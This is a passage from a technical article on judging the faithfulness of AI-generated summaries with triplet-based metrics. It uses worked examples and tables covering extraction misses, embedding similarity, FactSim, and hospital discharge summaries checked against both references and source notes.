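- it follows from a chain of generated triplets.

For example, (Solis, acquired, Norvent) and (Solis, based in, Lisbon) together cover (Norvent, has an owner based in, Lisbon). No one-to-one alignment is necessary, and wording matters much less than under exact match. The scores are

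$$R=\frac{\text{gold triplets covered}}{\text{all gold triplets}},\qquad P=\frac{\text{generated triplets that help to cover one}}{\text{all generated triplets}}$$

In a check of 50 search sessions, three judge models each agreed with human experts on more than 98.5% of coverage decisions.

The results show that precision alone can be misleading. With the same agent software, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a precision of 34.4% and a recall of 20.2%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 26.9% and a recall of 37.0%. Despite its lower precision, Claude found nearly twice as much of the expected information and had a higher F1, at 30.3 compared with 23.6.

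This precision doesn't measure faithfulness, because a true statement lowers the agent's score if it doesn't help to cover a gold triplet. An evaluator of summaries could instead compute precision from RefChecker's labels, with the source as the reference, and recall from a model's judgments of which gold triplets the summary covers. Someone would still have to decide which facts belong in the gold set.

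## Triplets extracted by language models and compared by similarity

RefChecker extracts triplets only from the summary. A metric that also extracts them from the source or the reference can miss a fact in either text, and each missed fact means one fewer match for the summary. Many recent metrics use language models to extract triplets, but these models still miss facts, and not always the same ones.

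### How missed extractions lower a perfect score

Suppose a summary and its gold text state the same $n$ facts, and the extractor finds each fact with probability $r$, independently in each text. It then gets about $nr$ triplets from each text. A fact produces a match only if the extractor finds it both times, which has probability $r^2$, so

$$P\approx R\approx\frac{nr^2}{nr}=r$$

With 100 facts and $r=0.9$, the extractor extracts 90 triplets from each text, of which 81 match, so precision and recall are both 0.90. With $r=0.6$, only 36 of 60 match, so 40% of the triplets in a perfect summary look like hallucinations. Google's 2019 end-to-end extractor, which found 56% of the labelled facts, would do slightly worse.

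If the extractor finds a share $r_S$ of the facts in the summary and $r_G$ of those in the gold text, precision is about $r_G$ and recall about $r_S$. So precision, which should measure faithfulness, depends on the share of facts the extractor finds in the gold text. This is a problem when the gold text is a long article. In *ATOM*, Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025) gave five language models increasingly long runs of news paragraphs, and all five extracted a smaller share of the facts as tuples as the text grew. A summariser could therefore score worse on long articles without making more errors.

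Missed extractions also make the score differences between summaries smaller than the real differences in faithfulness. If a share $p$ of a summary's facts agree with the gold text, precision is about $p\,r_G$. With $r_G=0.6$, a flawless summary scores 0.60 and one with an error in every ten facts scores 0.54.

The misses are rarely independent, because an extractor that fails on a sentence in the article will usually fail on a copy of it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between misses in the two texts, then

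$$P\approx r+\rho(1-r)$$

With $r=0.6$, precision rises to 0.80 for $\rho=0.5$ and to 1 for an exact copy. A summary that copies the source's wording but gets a tenth of its facts wrong could score about 0.90, more than the 0.60 a perfect paraphrase would get.

Spurious triplets usually lower the score further. If a share $q$ of the triplets from each text state real facts and the rest never match, precision and recall both fall to about $rq$, which is 0.81 when $r$ and $q$ are both 0.9. But when the extractor makes the same mistake in both texts, as FactSumm's did with "Spanish" in the Messi example, the spurious triplets match and raise the score.

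A complete gold set written by people has $r_G=1$. A perfect summary then has a precision of 1 unless the extraction adds spurious triplets, and missed extractions lower only recall. But real gold sets often have gaps. Ilves, Barbu and Übi (2026), in *Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Extraction*, ran Gemini 3 Pro on ten Wikipedia texts from the dataset DocRED, whose gold triplets come from Wikidata. Only 60 of the model's 156 triplets matched gold triplets, but three reviewers found that many of the other 96 were also in the text. For one text about a journalist, the gold set had two triplets, and the model found fifteen more that the text explicitly supports.

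### Variation between runs, prompts and models

Running the same extractor twice on the same text gives a direct measure of the problem. Lairgi and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 on the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles about COVID-19. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Each fact was a triplet with a start and an end date, either of which could be empty. They compared the sets $A$ and $B$ from two runs by their Jaccard similarity, which converts to F1:

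$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

The average Jaccard similarity was about 0.21, equivalent to an F1 of roughly 0.35, which is what an evaluator would get by scoring a paragraph against itself.

Extraction was more stable when Claude Sonnet 4 first split the paragraphs into single-fact statements. Jaccard similarity between reruns rose to about 0.55, although the reruns did not repeat the split. Against a human-checked gold set, recall for the undated triplets rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but precision fell from 0.67 to 0.57. Lairgi and colleagues attribute the fall to plausible facts that the model inferred while splitting.

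If two runs with recall $r$ miss triplets independently, their expected Jaccard similarity is $r/(2-r)$. This gives 0.25 and 0.56 for the two recall figures, close to the measured values. The match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out spurious triplets and the recall figures exclude dates. If no spurious triplet appeared in both runs, the predictions would fall to about 0.16 and 0.26, so the runs on the short statements probably repeated many of the same mistakes.

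Other kinds of extraction also vary between runs. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model list the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims three times from the same written-out reasoning, for two models. The results in the table are all converted to F1, but each study used its own rule for matching items.

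| Items extracted | F1 between runs |
|---|---|
| Dated facts from news paragraphs | 0.35 |
| Dated facts from one-fact statements | 0.71 |
| Issues from court judgments | 0.78 |
| Claims from reasoning | 0.88 and 0.94 |

Language models can give different answers from run to run even when asked for only a short list of details. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) asked seven models for seven details, such as species and temperature, from each of 18 research articles. Over five runs, 76.4% of the answers were right every time, 4.4% were wrong every time, and 19.2% changed between right and wrong.

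Some of the variation between runs is only in wording. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) compared triplets that a model produced without a source text. Exact matching found no match in the second run for 1,060 entities from the first, but 152 of them had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The other 908 (86%) had no counterpart that close.

Changing the model can matter more than repeating the run. On the ten DocRED texts, with exact match and a fixed list of 96 relations, Ilves and colleagues obtained these micro-averaged F1 scores (in %):

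| Model | Entities | Triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not the best or worst | 39.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not the best or worst | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.0 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-5.1 was the best at finding entities, so its low triplet score came mostly from the relations. The scorer rejected some relations because of their labels, such as "parent organization" where the gold set had "part of". Two capable extractors can label the same relation differently, so an evaluator should use the same extractor for both texts and for every summariser in a comparison.

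The choice of prompt also affects accuracy. In *TextMineX* (2025), which extracts triplets from documents about clearing landmines, one style of prompt with demonstrations gave the best accuracy for all five models. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) recommends treating agreement between prompts as a measure of stability rather than accuracy, since a model can miss the same fact under every prompt.

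### Several triplet sets for each text

An evaluator can extract triplets several times if one extraction is unreliable. Latipov, Holenderski and Meratnia (2025), in *Triple-based Factual Correctness Evaluation of AI-Generated Summaries*, generate several sets of triplets for both the summary and the source document and measure the overlap between them. The research project AIMS5.0, which supported the work, gives the example "Machine A produced 120 units on Line 3". The source yields one triplet for the units and one for the line, and the summary yields only the first. The tool treats the missing triplet as an omission from the summary, but the triplet would also be missing if the summary had named the line and the extractor had failed to detect it.

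They tested the method on FRANK, the set of 2,250 news summaries introduced earlier. For FRANK, three crowd workers judged each sentence as factual or not, and a summary's rating is the average over its sentences. The summaries come from nine systems, all from 2021 or before. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* reports these correlations for older metrics, after removing differences between systems and datasets:

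| Metric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Open triplets compared by vectors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Latipov and colleagues found that averaging over several triplet sets still did worse than the leading metrics, but that the single best set did better than them and "almost always matches human judgments".

The second result is useful only if an evaluator can identify the best set without seeing the human ratings. Such close agreement, on a dataset where other metrics do so poorly, suggests that the set was chosen using the ratings. If so, the result is an upper limit on what the method could achieve with perfect selection, and an evaluator could use only the averaged version in practice.

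Choosing among triplet sets after seeing the human ratings can produce a high correlation even when the scores are random. Suppose five triplet sets give each summary five random scores between 0 and 1, and the human ratings are spread evenly over the same range. If the evaluator keeps the score closest to each summary's rating, the correlation is 0.89. With three scores, it is 0.73. Choosing one extraction method for the whole dataset inflates the correlation far less, since the best of five random metrics would have an expected correlation of only about 0.02 on 2,250 summaries. Making the choice on separate data avoids the inflation entirely. For example, FRANK used a pilot study to set the similarity threshold for its triplet metric.

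Averaging might help so little because it evens out chance differences between extractions but doesn't recover the facts that each one misses. With $r=0.6$, the average score of a perfect summary is still 0.6. Pooling the triplets from several extractions of the source should work better. If misses were independent, three extractions would find $1-0.4^3$, or 94%, of the source's facts, and a perfect summary's precision would rise to 0.94. The gain would be smaller in practice because extractions share some misses. The pool would also include their mistakes, and a mistaken source triplet can make a false claim in the summary look supported.

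### FactSim: coverage and consistency in product reviews

Paraphrase would remain a problem even if extraction were perfect. *FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026), by researchers at the online retailer MercadoLibre, deals with it by comparing vectors. The metric is used for opinion summarisation of product reviews, where a good summary reports what many customers said.

GPT-4 reduces each text to pairs of a subject and a description, such as (shoes, comfortable). These are simpler than triplets because the relation is always "is". The prompt limits each part to one word and requires paraphrasing where necessary, so "not fast at all" becomes "slow". An embedding model then turns each pair into a vector.

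Let $S$ be the pairs from the summary and $G$ the pairs from all the reviews, including repeats. The similarity of two pairs is the cosine of their vectors, with negative values set to zero. The two component scores are

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(s,g),\qquad \text{consistency}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max_{g\in G}\text{sim}(s,g)$$

and FactSim is their harmonic mean. Coverage is a soft recall and consistency a soft precision, with no one-to-one alignment. Because repeats stay in $G$, a point that six customers make counts six times towards coverage.

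Anghinoni and Sanchez illustrate the metric by comparing short claims with "The car is fast":

| Claim | Pair | FactSim | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car is not slow | (car, fast) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| The car is quick | (car, quick) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| The car is pretty fast around the corners | (car, fast) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| The car is slow | (car, slow) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
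| The car is not fast | (car, slow) | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| The car is sluggish | (car, sluggish) | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

FactSim scores every claim that agrees higher than any that disagrees, while ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both give their highest score to a contradiction. But most of FactSim's advantage comes from the language model, which turns "not slow" into "fast" before any vectors are compared. The vectors alone separate "quick" from "slow" by only 0.08. The one-word limit also discards detail, so a car that is "fast around the corners" is recorded only as "fast".

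Because opposite claims get high similarity scores, a summary that contradicts most of the reviews can still get a high FactSim score. Suppose three reviews call the car fast and one calls it slow. A summary that says only "The car is slow" has a coverage of $(3\times0.76+1)/4=0.82$ and a consistency of 1, because one review agrees with it. Its FactSim score is 0.90, compared with 0.97 for a summary that reports the majority view.

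A necklace example in the paper shows how a missed extraction can make a faithful statement look invented. Two of the eight reviews recommend the necklace, one of them "strongly", but the extractor apparently missed both recommendations. Anghinoni and Sanchez describe (pendant, recommended), which was extracted from the summary, as the summariser's own conclusion, absent from the reviews.

For a test against human ratings, they used OpinSummEval, in which 14 systems summarised 100 sets of eight reviews. These are the Kendall rank correlations for FactSim and for BARTScore, the best metric overall at system level:

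| Human rating | FactSim, systems | BARTScore, systems | FactSim, summaries | BARTScore, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main aspects | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Doesn't contradict itself | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Matches the reviews' sentiment | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Readability | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Among 16 metrics, FactSim ranked 4.3 on average for systems and 3.8 for summaries. With only 14 systems, an unrelated metric's correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.20, so small gaps in the system columns could easily be due to chance. FactSim's correlation of 0.42 with readability, which it isn't designed to measure, suggests that part of its agreement reflects the general quality of the systems.

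None of the four ratings directly measures whether the reviews support each claim. The closest is sentiment, but a summary could match the reviews' sentiment and still include a made-up feature. The test also doesn't include a version of FactSim with exact matching, so it doesn't show how much the vectors contribute beyond GPT-4's paraphrasing.

### Opposites, numbers and names

Vectors help match paraphrases because words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. But opposites also occur in similar contexts, and *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that "hot" and "cold", or "cat" and "dog", can look as similar as real synonyms.

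Negation can have almost no effect on the cosine similarity of long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. FactSim's short pairs avoid this failure, but triplets with long components would not.

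Names and numbers are harder to rewrite than phrases like "not fast". *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) tested 50 names that combined a variation of "John" with different surnames, and found it difficult to tell whether similar names referred to the same person. Lairgi and colleagues warn that their method, which merges entities with similar vectors, can confuse GPT-5 with GPT-3.5. The method did well overall, with an F1 of 0.994 for entities in their news data, but one wrong name or version number can be enough to make a summary unfaithful.

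There is no standard similarity threshold for a match. FRANK's triplet metric used 0.6. Lairgi and colleagues used 0.8 for entities and 0.7 for relations, based on the average similarity of pairs that mean the same thing. Such pairs show how many paraphrases a threshold would miss, but not how many opposites or wrong names it would accept. *LLM-based Zero-shot Triple Extraction for Automated Ontology Generation from Software Engineering Standards* (2025) reports precision and recall at every threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05, so readers can see whether a result depends on the threshold.

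Using the similarity score itself as credit avoids the need for a threshold, but in *TextMineX* the semantic similarity score barely distinguished the five models. A more cautious rule would compare relations by similarity but require names, dates and quantities to match exactly once their format is standardised. This rule would accept "bought" for "acquired" and reject "Madrid" for "Lisbon", but it would need a list of aliases to accept "Solis Ltd" for "Solis".

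*Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) pairs the triplets with the most similar spelling, then uses Llama 3.1 to judge whether the two in each pair mean the same thing. Its judgments matched human judgments on 95% of 150 pairs. But because the pairing depends on spelling, a paraphrase can be paired with the wrong triplet before the model judges it. And if the extractor missed the fact in the source, there is no correct triplet to pair it with.

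## Discharge summaries: agreement with a reference and support in the source

Even with perfect extraction and matching, a match with a reference summary doesn't show that the source supports the fact. This matters a great deal for hospital discharge summaries. A doctor writes one when a patient leaves, recording what happened during the stay and what should happen next, such as which drugs to take. Doctors often make these plans at discharge, so earlier notes may contain little about them.

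Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, checked every fact in doctors' and models' discharge summaries against both the other summary and the patient's notes. They extracted the facts as short statements rather than triplets. Under the extraction prompt, each statement should make one claim about one subject with "one main relation, attribute, event, value, or status", which is close to a triplet, but it should also keep the negations, dates and qualifiers that triplets often lose. Both checks would work the same way on triplets.

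### Two checks on every fact

The data came from 200 admissions in MIMIC-III, a collection of anonymised hospital records. For each admission, a general model (Llama-3.3-70B) and a medical model (Med42-v2-70B) each wrote a summary from the same notes by doctors, nurses and other staff, including scan reports. The reference was the doctor's discharge summary, which the models did not see.

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, then did three things:

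1. It split each summary into statements.
2. It compared each statement with the notes and accepted it as supported only if they contained every meaningful detail. It had to quote the supporting passage.
3. It compared each statement with the whole of the other summary, under an equally strict rule.

The statements in the two sets of summaries are not matched one to one, so the number of matches depends on which set is checked against the other. Among the supported statements, 3,240 of Llama's appeared in the doctors' summaries, and 2,091 of the doctors' appeared in Llama's.

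| Statements by | Number | Supported by the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 33,522 | 18.8% |
| Llama | 10,417 | 65.4% |
| Med42 | 11,900 | 63.5% |

If a model reproduced every statement in the doctors' summaries that the notes support and added nothing else, it would have made no mistakes, but its recall against those summaries would be only 0.19 and its F1 0.32.

A doctor's statement can be correct without support in these notes. For example, a doctor could have looked up a dose in the hospital's tables of laboratory results and drug orders, which the models and the judge did not have. The models could read only a limited amount of text, so the team cut the latest notes for 86 admissions. These cuts don't explain the low share of supported statements, because the share was even lower (14.3%) in the 114 admissions with complete notes.

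Some of the labels are probably wrong. Five clinicians agreed with 19 of 20 decisions about support, but with such a small sample the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. In a larger check, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 89.9% of the "supported" labels and 86.0% of the "unsupported" ones. If those rates apply equally to doctors' and models' statements, Claude would find support for about 28% of the doctors' statements and 64% of Llama's, which is a smaller gap than reported but still a large one.

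Dua and colleagues found a similar gap when they repeated the study with Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so we can't infer much about current systems from their error rates, but the finding about the doctors' summaries doesn't depend on how good the models are.

### Four outcomes for a generated fact

Each generated fact can be matched or unmatched in the gold set, and supported or unsupported by the source. Suppose a model summarises the stay of a patient with pneumonia, and the doctor's summary provides eight gold triplets. The model's summary has these ten:

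| Generated triplet | In the doctor's summary | In the notes |
|---|---|---|
| (patient, admitted with, pneumonia) | Yes | Yes |
| (chest X-ray, showed, opacity) | Yes | Yes |
| (patient, received, ceftriaxone) | Yes | Yes |
| (patient, has, asthma) | Yes | Yes |
| (patient, stopped needing, oxygen) | Yes | Yes |
| (patient, should see, family doctor in two weeks) | Yes | No |
| (patient, has allergy to, latex) | No | Yes |
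| (patient, lives with, daughter) | No | Yes |
| (blood cultures, grew, no bacteria) | No | Yes |
| (patient, has, diabetes) | No | No |

Precision is 0.6 against the reference and 0.8 against the source. Anyone who treated reference precision as a measure of faithfulness would count all four mismatches as hallucinations, but three of them come straight from the notes, and only the diabetes is hallucinated. They would also miss a second hallucination, the appointment, which nothing in the notes supports but which matches the reference because it happens to agree with the doctor's plan.

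The model also missed two gold triplets. The notes contain (patient, started on, prednisone) but not (patient, discharged on, amoxicillin), because the doctor decided on amoxicillin after the last note. Recall is therefore 6/8, or 0.75, and counts both omissions equally, although the model could have avoided only the first.

Dua and colleagues' counts show the same four outcomes on a larger scale:

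| Outcome for a generated fact | Invented summary | Llama | Med42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched and supported | 5 | 3,240 (31%) | 2,731 (23%) |
| Matched but unsupported | 1 | 946 (9%) | 635 (5%) |
| Unmatched but supported | 3 | 3,574 (34%) | 4,829 (41%) |
| Neither | 1 | 2,657 (26%) | 3,705 (31%) |

For both models, the notes supported 57% of the statements that didn't match the reference. The notes did not support 23% of Llama's statements that did match, or 19% of Med42's. Llama's precision against the reference is much higher than Med42's (0.40 versus 0.28), but their precision against the notes is almost equal (0.65 and 0.64).

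Not all the unsupported statements are clear hallucinations, because the judge rejected a statement if a single detail was missing from the notes. It also used the same label for missing and contradicted details, so the counts don't separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations.

Dua and colleagues condense these outcomes into two overlap scores, one for supported facts and one for unsupported facts. If $S$ and $G$ are the generated and reference facts of one kind, $m_S$ is the number of generated facts that the reference covers, and $m_G$ is the number of reference facts that the generated summary covers, then

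$$\text{Soft IoU}=\frac{M}{|S|+|G|-M},\qquad M=\frac{m_S+m_G}{2}$$

The score is the Jaccard similarity with an averaged count of matches. Llama's mean score per admission was 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for unsupported ones. Med42's mean scores were 0.236 and 0.026.

Much of this roughly ninefold difference comes from the sizes of the sets. The doctors' summaries had 27,221 unsupported facts and Llama's had 3,603. Even if each of Llama's unsupported facts had matched a different one of the doctors', the score pooled over all admissions would have been only 0.13. Llama's precision against the reference is 48% for its supported facts and 26% for its unsupported ones, a much smaller difference.

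Across Llama's summaries, ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the overlap in unsupported facts and only 0.10 with the overlap in supported facts. A developer who selects models by ROUGE may therefore favour those that imitate what doctors typically add, whether or not the notes contain it.

### Equal scores for different errors

The invented summary has an F1 of 0.67 against the reference. So does any summary with six matches if the two sets have 18 triplets in total:

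| Generated | Gold | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

Precision and recall distinguish the six omissions in the first row from the six additions in the last, but they don't show whether those additions are made up or are useful details from the notes.

The real summaries show a similar pattern. Pooled over all admissions, Llama has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.08 against the doctors' summaries, and Med42 has 0.28 and 0.10. Their F1 scores are close, at 0.13 and 0.15. Dua and colleagues had a language model compare the two models' summaries of each patient without being told which model produced which. In its comparisons, Med42 omitted fewer supported facts in 98 cases and Llama in 48, while Llama added fewer unsupported facts in 135 cases and Med42 in 61.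 Neither model was clearly better on overall clinical quality.

All of these scores also give every fact the same weight, as Dua and colleagues acknowledge. Overstating the dose of a blood thinner tenfold lowers a summary's score no more than describing a small bruise as large. An evaluator could instead weight triplets by importance. If the false diagnosis of diabetes counted five times as much as any other triplet, the invented summary's precision against the source would fall from 0.80 to 0.57.

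Studies in which doctors graded the errors show how much the weights could matter. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes. Language models had written the notes from transcripts of 25 consultations, using 18 different prompts and workflows. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

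| Error | All | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences in the notes | 191 | 84 (44%) |
| Omitted sentences from the transcripts | 1,712 | 286 (17%) |

Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations, but major omissions were only 3.4 times as common as major hallucinations. A score that weights every error equally would therefore make omissions look more important, relative to hallucinations, than the doctors thought they were.

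Two writers can also make different numbers of errors even when the average severity is similar. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 doctors reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. The reviewers found an average of 2.91 errors in the model's summaries and 1.82 in the doctors'. The average potential harm per error was almost identical, at 1.35 and 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 7. Six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' could have caused permanent harm or worse. Overall, the reviewers rated the model's summaries as more harmful, at 0.84 compared with 0.36.

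### Errors and gaps in the reference

The doctors' 1.82 errors per summary show that a reference can be wrong or incomplete. In news datasets, the way researchers collected the references adds to the problem. XSum uses the opening sentence of each article as the reference and the rest as the source, so any fact that appears only in the opening sentence is missing from the source.

In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the reference says the cyclist Katie Archibald won at the European track championships in Paris, but the source text they print mentions neither the championships nor Paris. A faithful summariser would miss the reference triplets containing these details, while one that guessed "Paris" would score a match. They also include a CNN/DailyMail reference that reads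 only "Bachelorette spoiler alert".

SummFC is a filtered version of three news datasets. Three automatic checkers scored the references, and the lowest-scoring quarter according to each was removed, leaving between 53% and 58% of the training examples. The removed examples were not necessarily faulty, because the filter cut a quarter for each checker regardless of quality. On XSum, a model trained on the filtered set scored better on all three checkers than one trained on the full set. However, the same checkers were used to select the training data, and no human raters confirmed the improvement.

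*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) reports that almost every reference summary for this task has some unsupported content, so discarding those references would leave few. The project trained a model to revise the unsupported sentences instead. In one example, the revision removes two medicines that the source doesn't support, Robitussin and codeine, and adds a form of breathing support that the source mentions twice.

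Faulty references also affect systems trained on them. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), fine-tuning on summaries by clinicians nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, to 57. This is probably because the model learned to add the kinds of facts that clinicians know from elsewhere.

### Unsupported facts that are true

Checking against the source catches such additions, but it also rejects true ones. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, studied 800 summaries that the model BART generated from XSum articles. One article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct and help the reader.

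They labelled all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in the summaries, using Wikipedia and web searches to check those that the article didn't support:

| Entity | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false, or impossible to verify | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents the article | 55 | 1.9% |

About half of the entities that went beyond the article were true. Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of such additions were false, but they studied older systems and marked whole stretches of text, so they could mark a passage as false for one wrong detail even if it also contained true names.

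Whether people or models look more reliable can depend on the evidence the checker uses. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human reference summaries with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using four automatic methods that split a summary into short claims and check each one. With both the source and the web as evidence, the human summaries scored higher on average. With only the source, the human summaries still led on four of the five datasets, by about 0.06, but came last on SciNews, where they scored 0.689 and the models scored between 0.724 and 0.752.

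On SciNews, the human summaries were more factual than the models' summaries but less faithful to the source papers. SciNews pairs research papers with summaries for general readers, and people who write for that audience often add background that the paper leaves out. The score for the human summaries recovered when the checkers could use the web again, which suggests that most of the additions were true.

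General knowledge is much less useful for checking a discharge summary. A web search can confirm who led the European Commission, but not whether a particular patient has diabetes. The relevant outside evidence would be the doctor's knowledge or the rest of the patient's record, such as the missing drug orders.

### Averaging in human labels

Metrics are usually tested against human judgements, but people don't always apply the strict definition of faithfulness, under which one unsupported statement makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues' results for single sentences suggested that people often let small errors pass. They also used five language models to score every sentence in four collections of texts, mostly summaries, that already had overall labels. On two of the collections, the overall labels correlated more strongly with the average sentence score than with the lowest one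 for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

The difference was sometimes small, but the team's simulation shows that a small difference doesn't rule out a large bias. In one collection, the correlation with the average would be only 0.03 higher even if 60% of labels came from people who accepted a summary when at least half of its sentences were faithful.

The team then reread a sample of summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. They confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. Leftover website text was a common error, especially in a collection that uses CNN/DailyMail references.

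The errors that people missed in single sentences were often small enough to affect only one triplet. One sentence refers to Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another reports a 40% rise in sales-tax collection, although the source states only that collection stood at 40%. A third describes support for a resolution as unanimous, although the source records only that "the ayes have it".

Triplet precision is also an average, so its correlation with human labels may be high partly because small errors have little effect on either. Labels for individual facts would be a better test, because a rater who judges the resolution number on its own is less likely to overlook it.

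### What only a reference can measure

Despite their faults, references can be used to check whether a summary includes the important facts, which a comparison with the source cannot show. Guo and colleagues kept using ROUGE-2 because, in 2022, they knew of no metric that could measure coverage of the important information without a reference. As a compromise, they removed suspect references from the test set before calculating the score.

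The problem is harder when the source is long. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) used hospital data in which the notes for one admission averaged 703 sentences and the doctor's account of the stay averaged 23.5. A summary that listed only the patient's meals could have perfect precision against the notes but be useless to the next doctor.

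Omission is a practical problem too. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. They found no significant difference in correctness between the model's summaries and the doctors', but rated the model's as less complete (a median of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the doctors'). Precision against the source would not have revealed the difference in completeness.

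People can also judge omissions directly from the source, as the doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study did when they marked which missing sentences were clinically relevant. But these judgments serve the same purpose as a reference, and doctors have to make them again for every new summary, while a written reference can be reused. The people who write references also still seem to choose well what to include. In the study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, raters considered the human summaries more informative than those of all five models.

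An evaluator can keep this advantage and reduce the unfairness by calculating recall only over the gold facts that the source supports. In the invented example, the notes contain six of the eight gold triplets and the model included five of those six, so recall rises from 0.75 to 0.83. The same change raises Llama's recall from 8% to 33% and Med42's from 10% to 43%. Together with precision against the notes, these figures show that the two models were about equally faithful and that Med42 included more of what the doctors considered important.

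This recall leaves out most of what doctors add at discharge, including plans that a patient's next doctor may need most. If a hospital wants a model to draft those plans, it has to give the model the drug orders and appointments, which can then count as part of the source. The score would still depend on what one doctor chose to include, and another doctor might well have mentioned the latex allergy.
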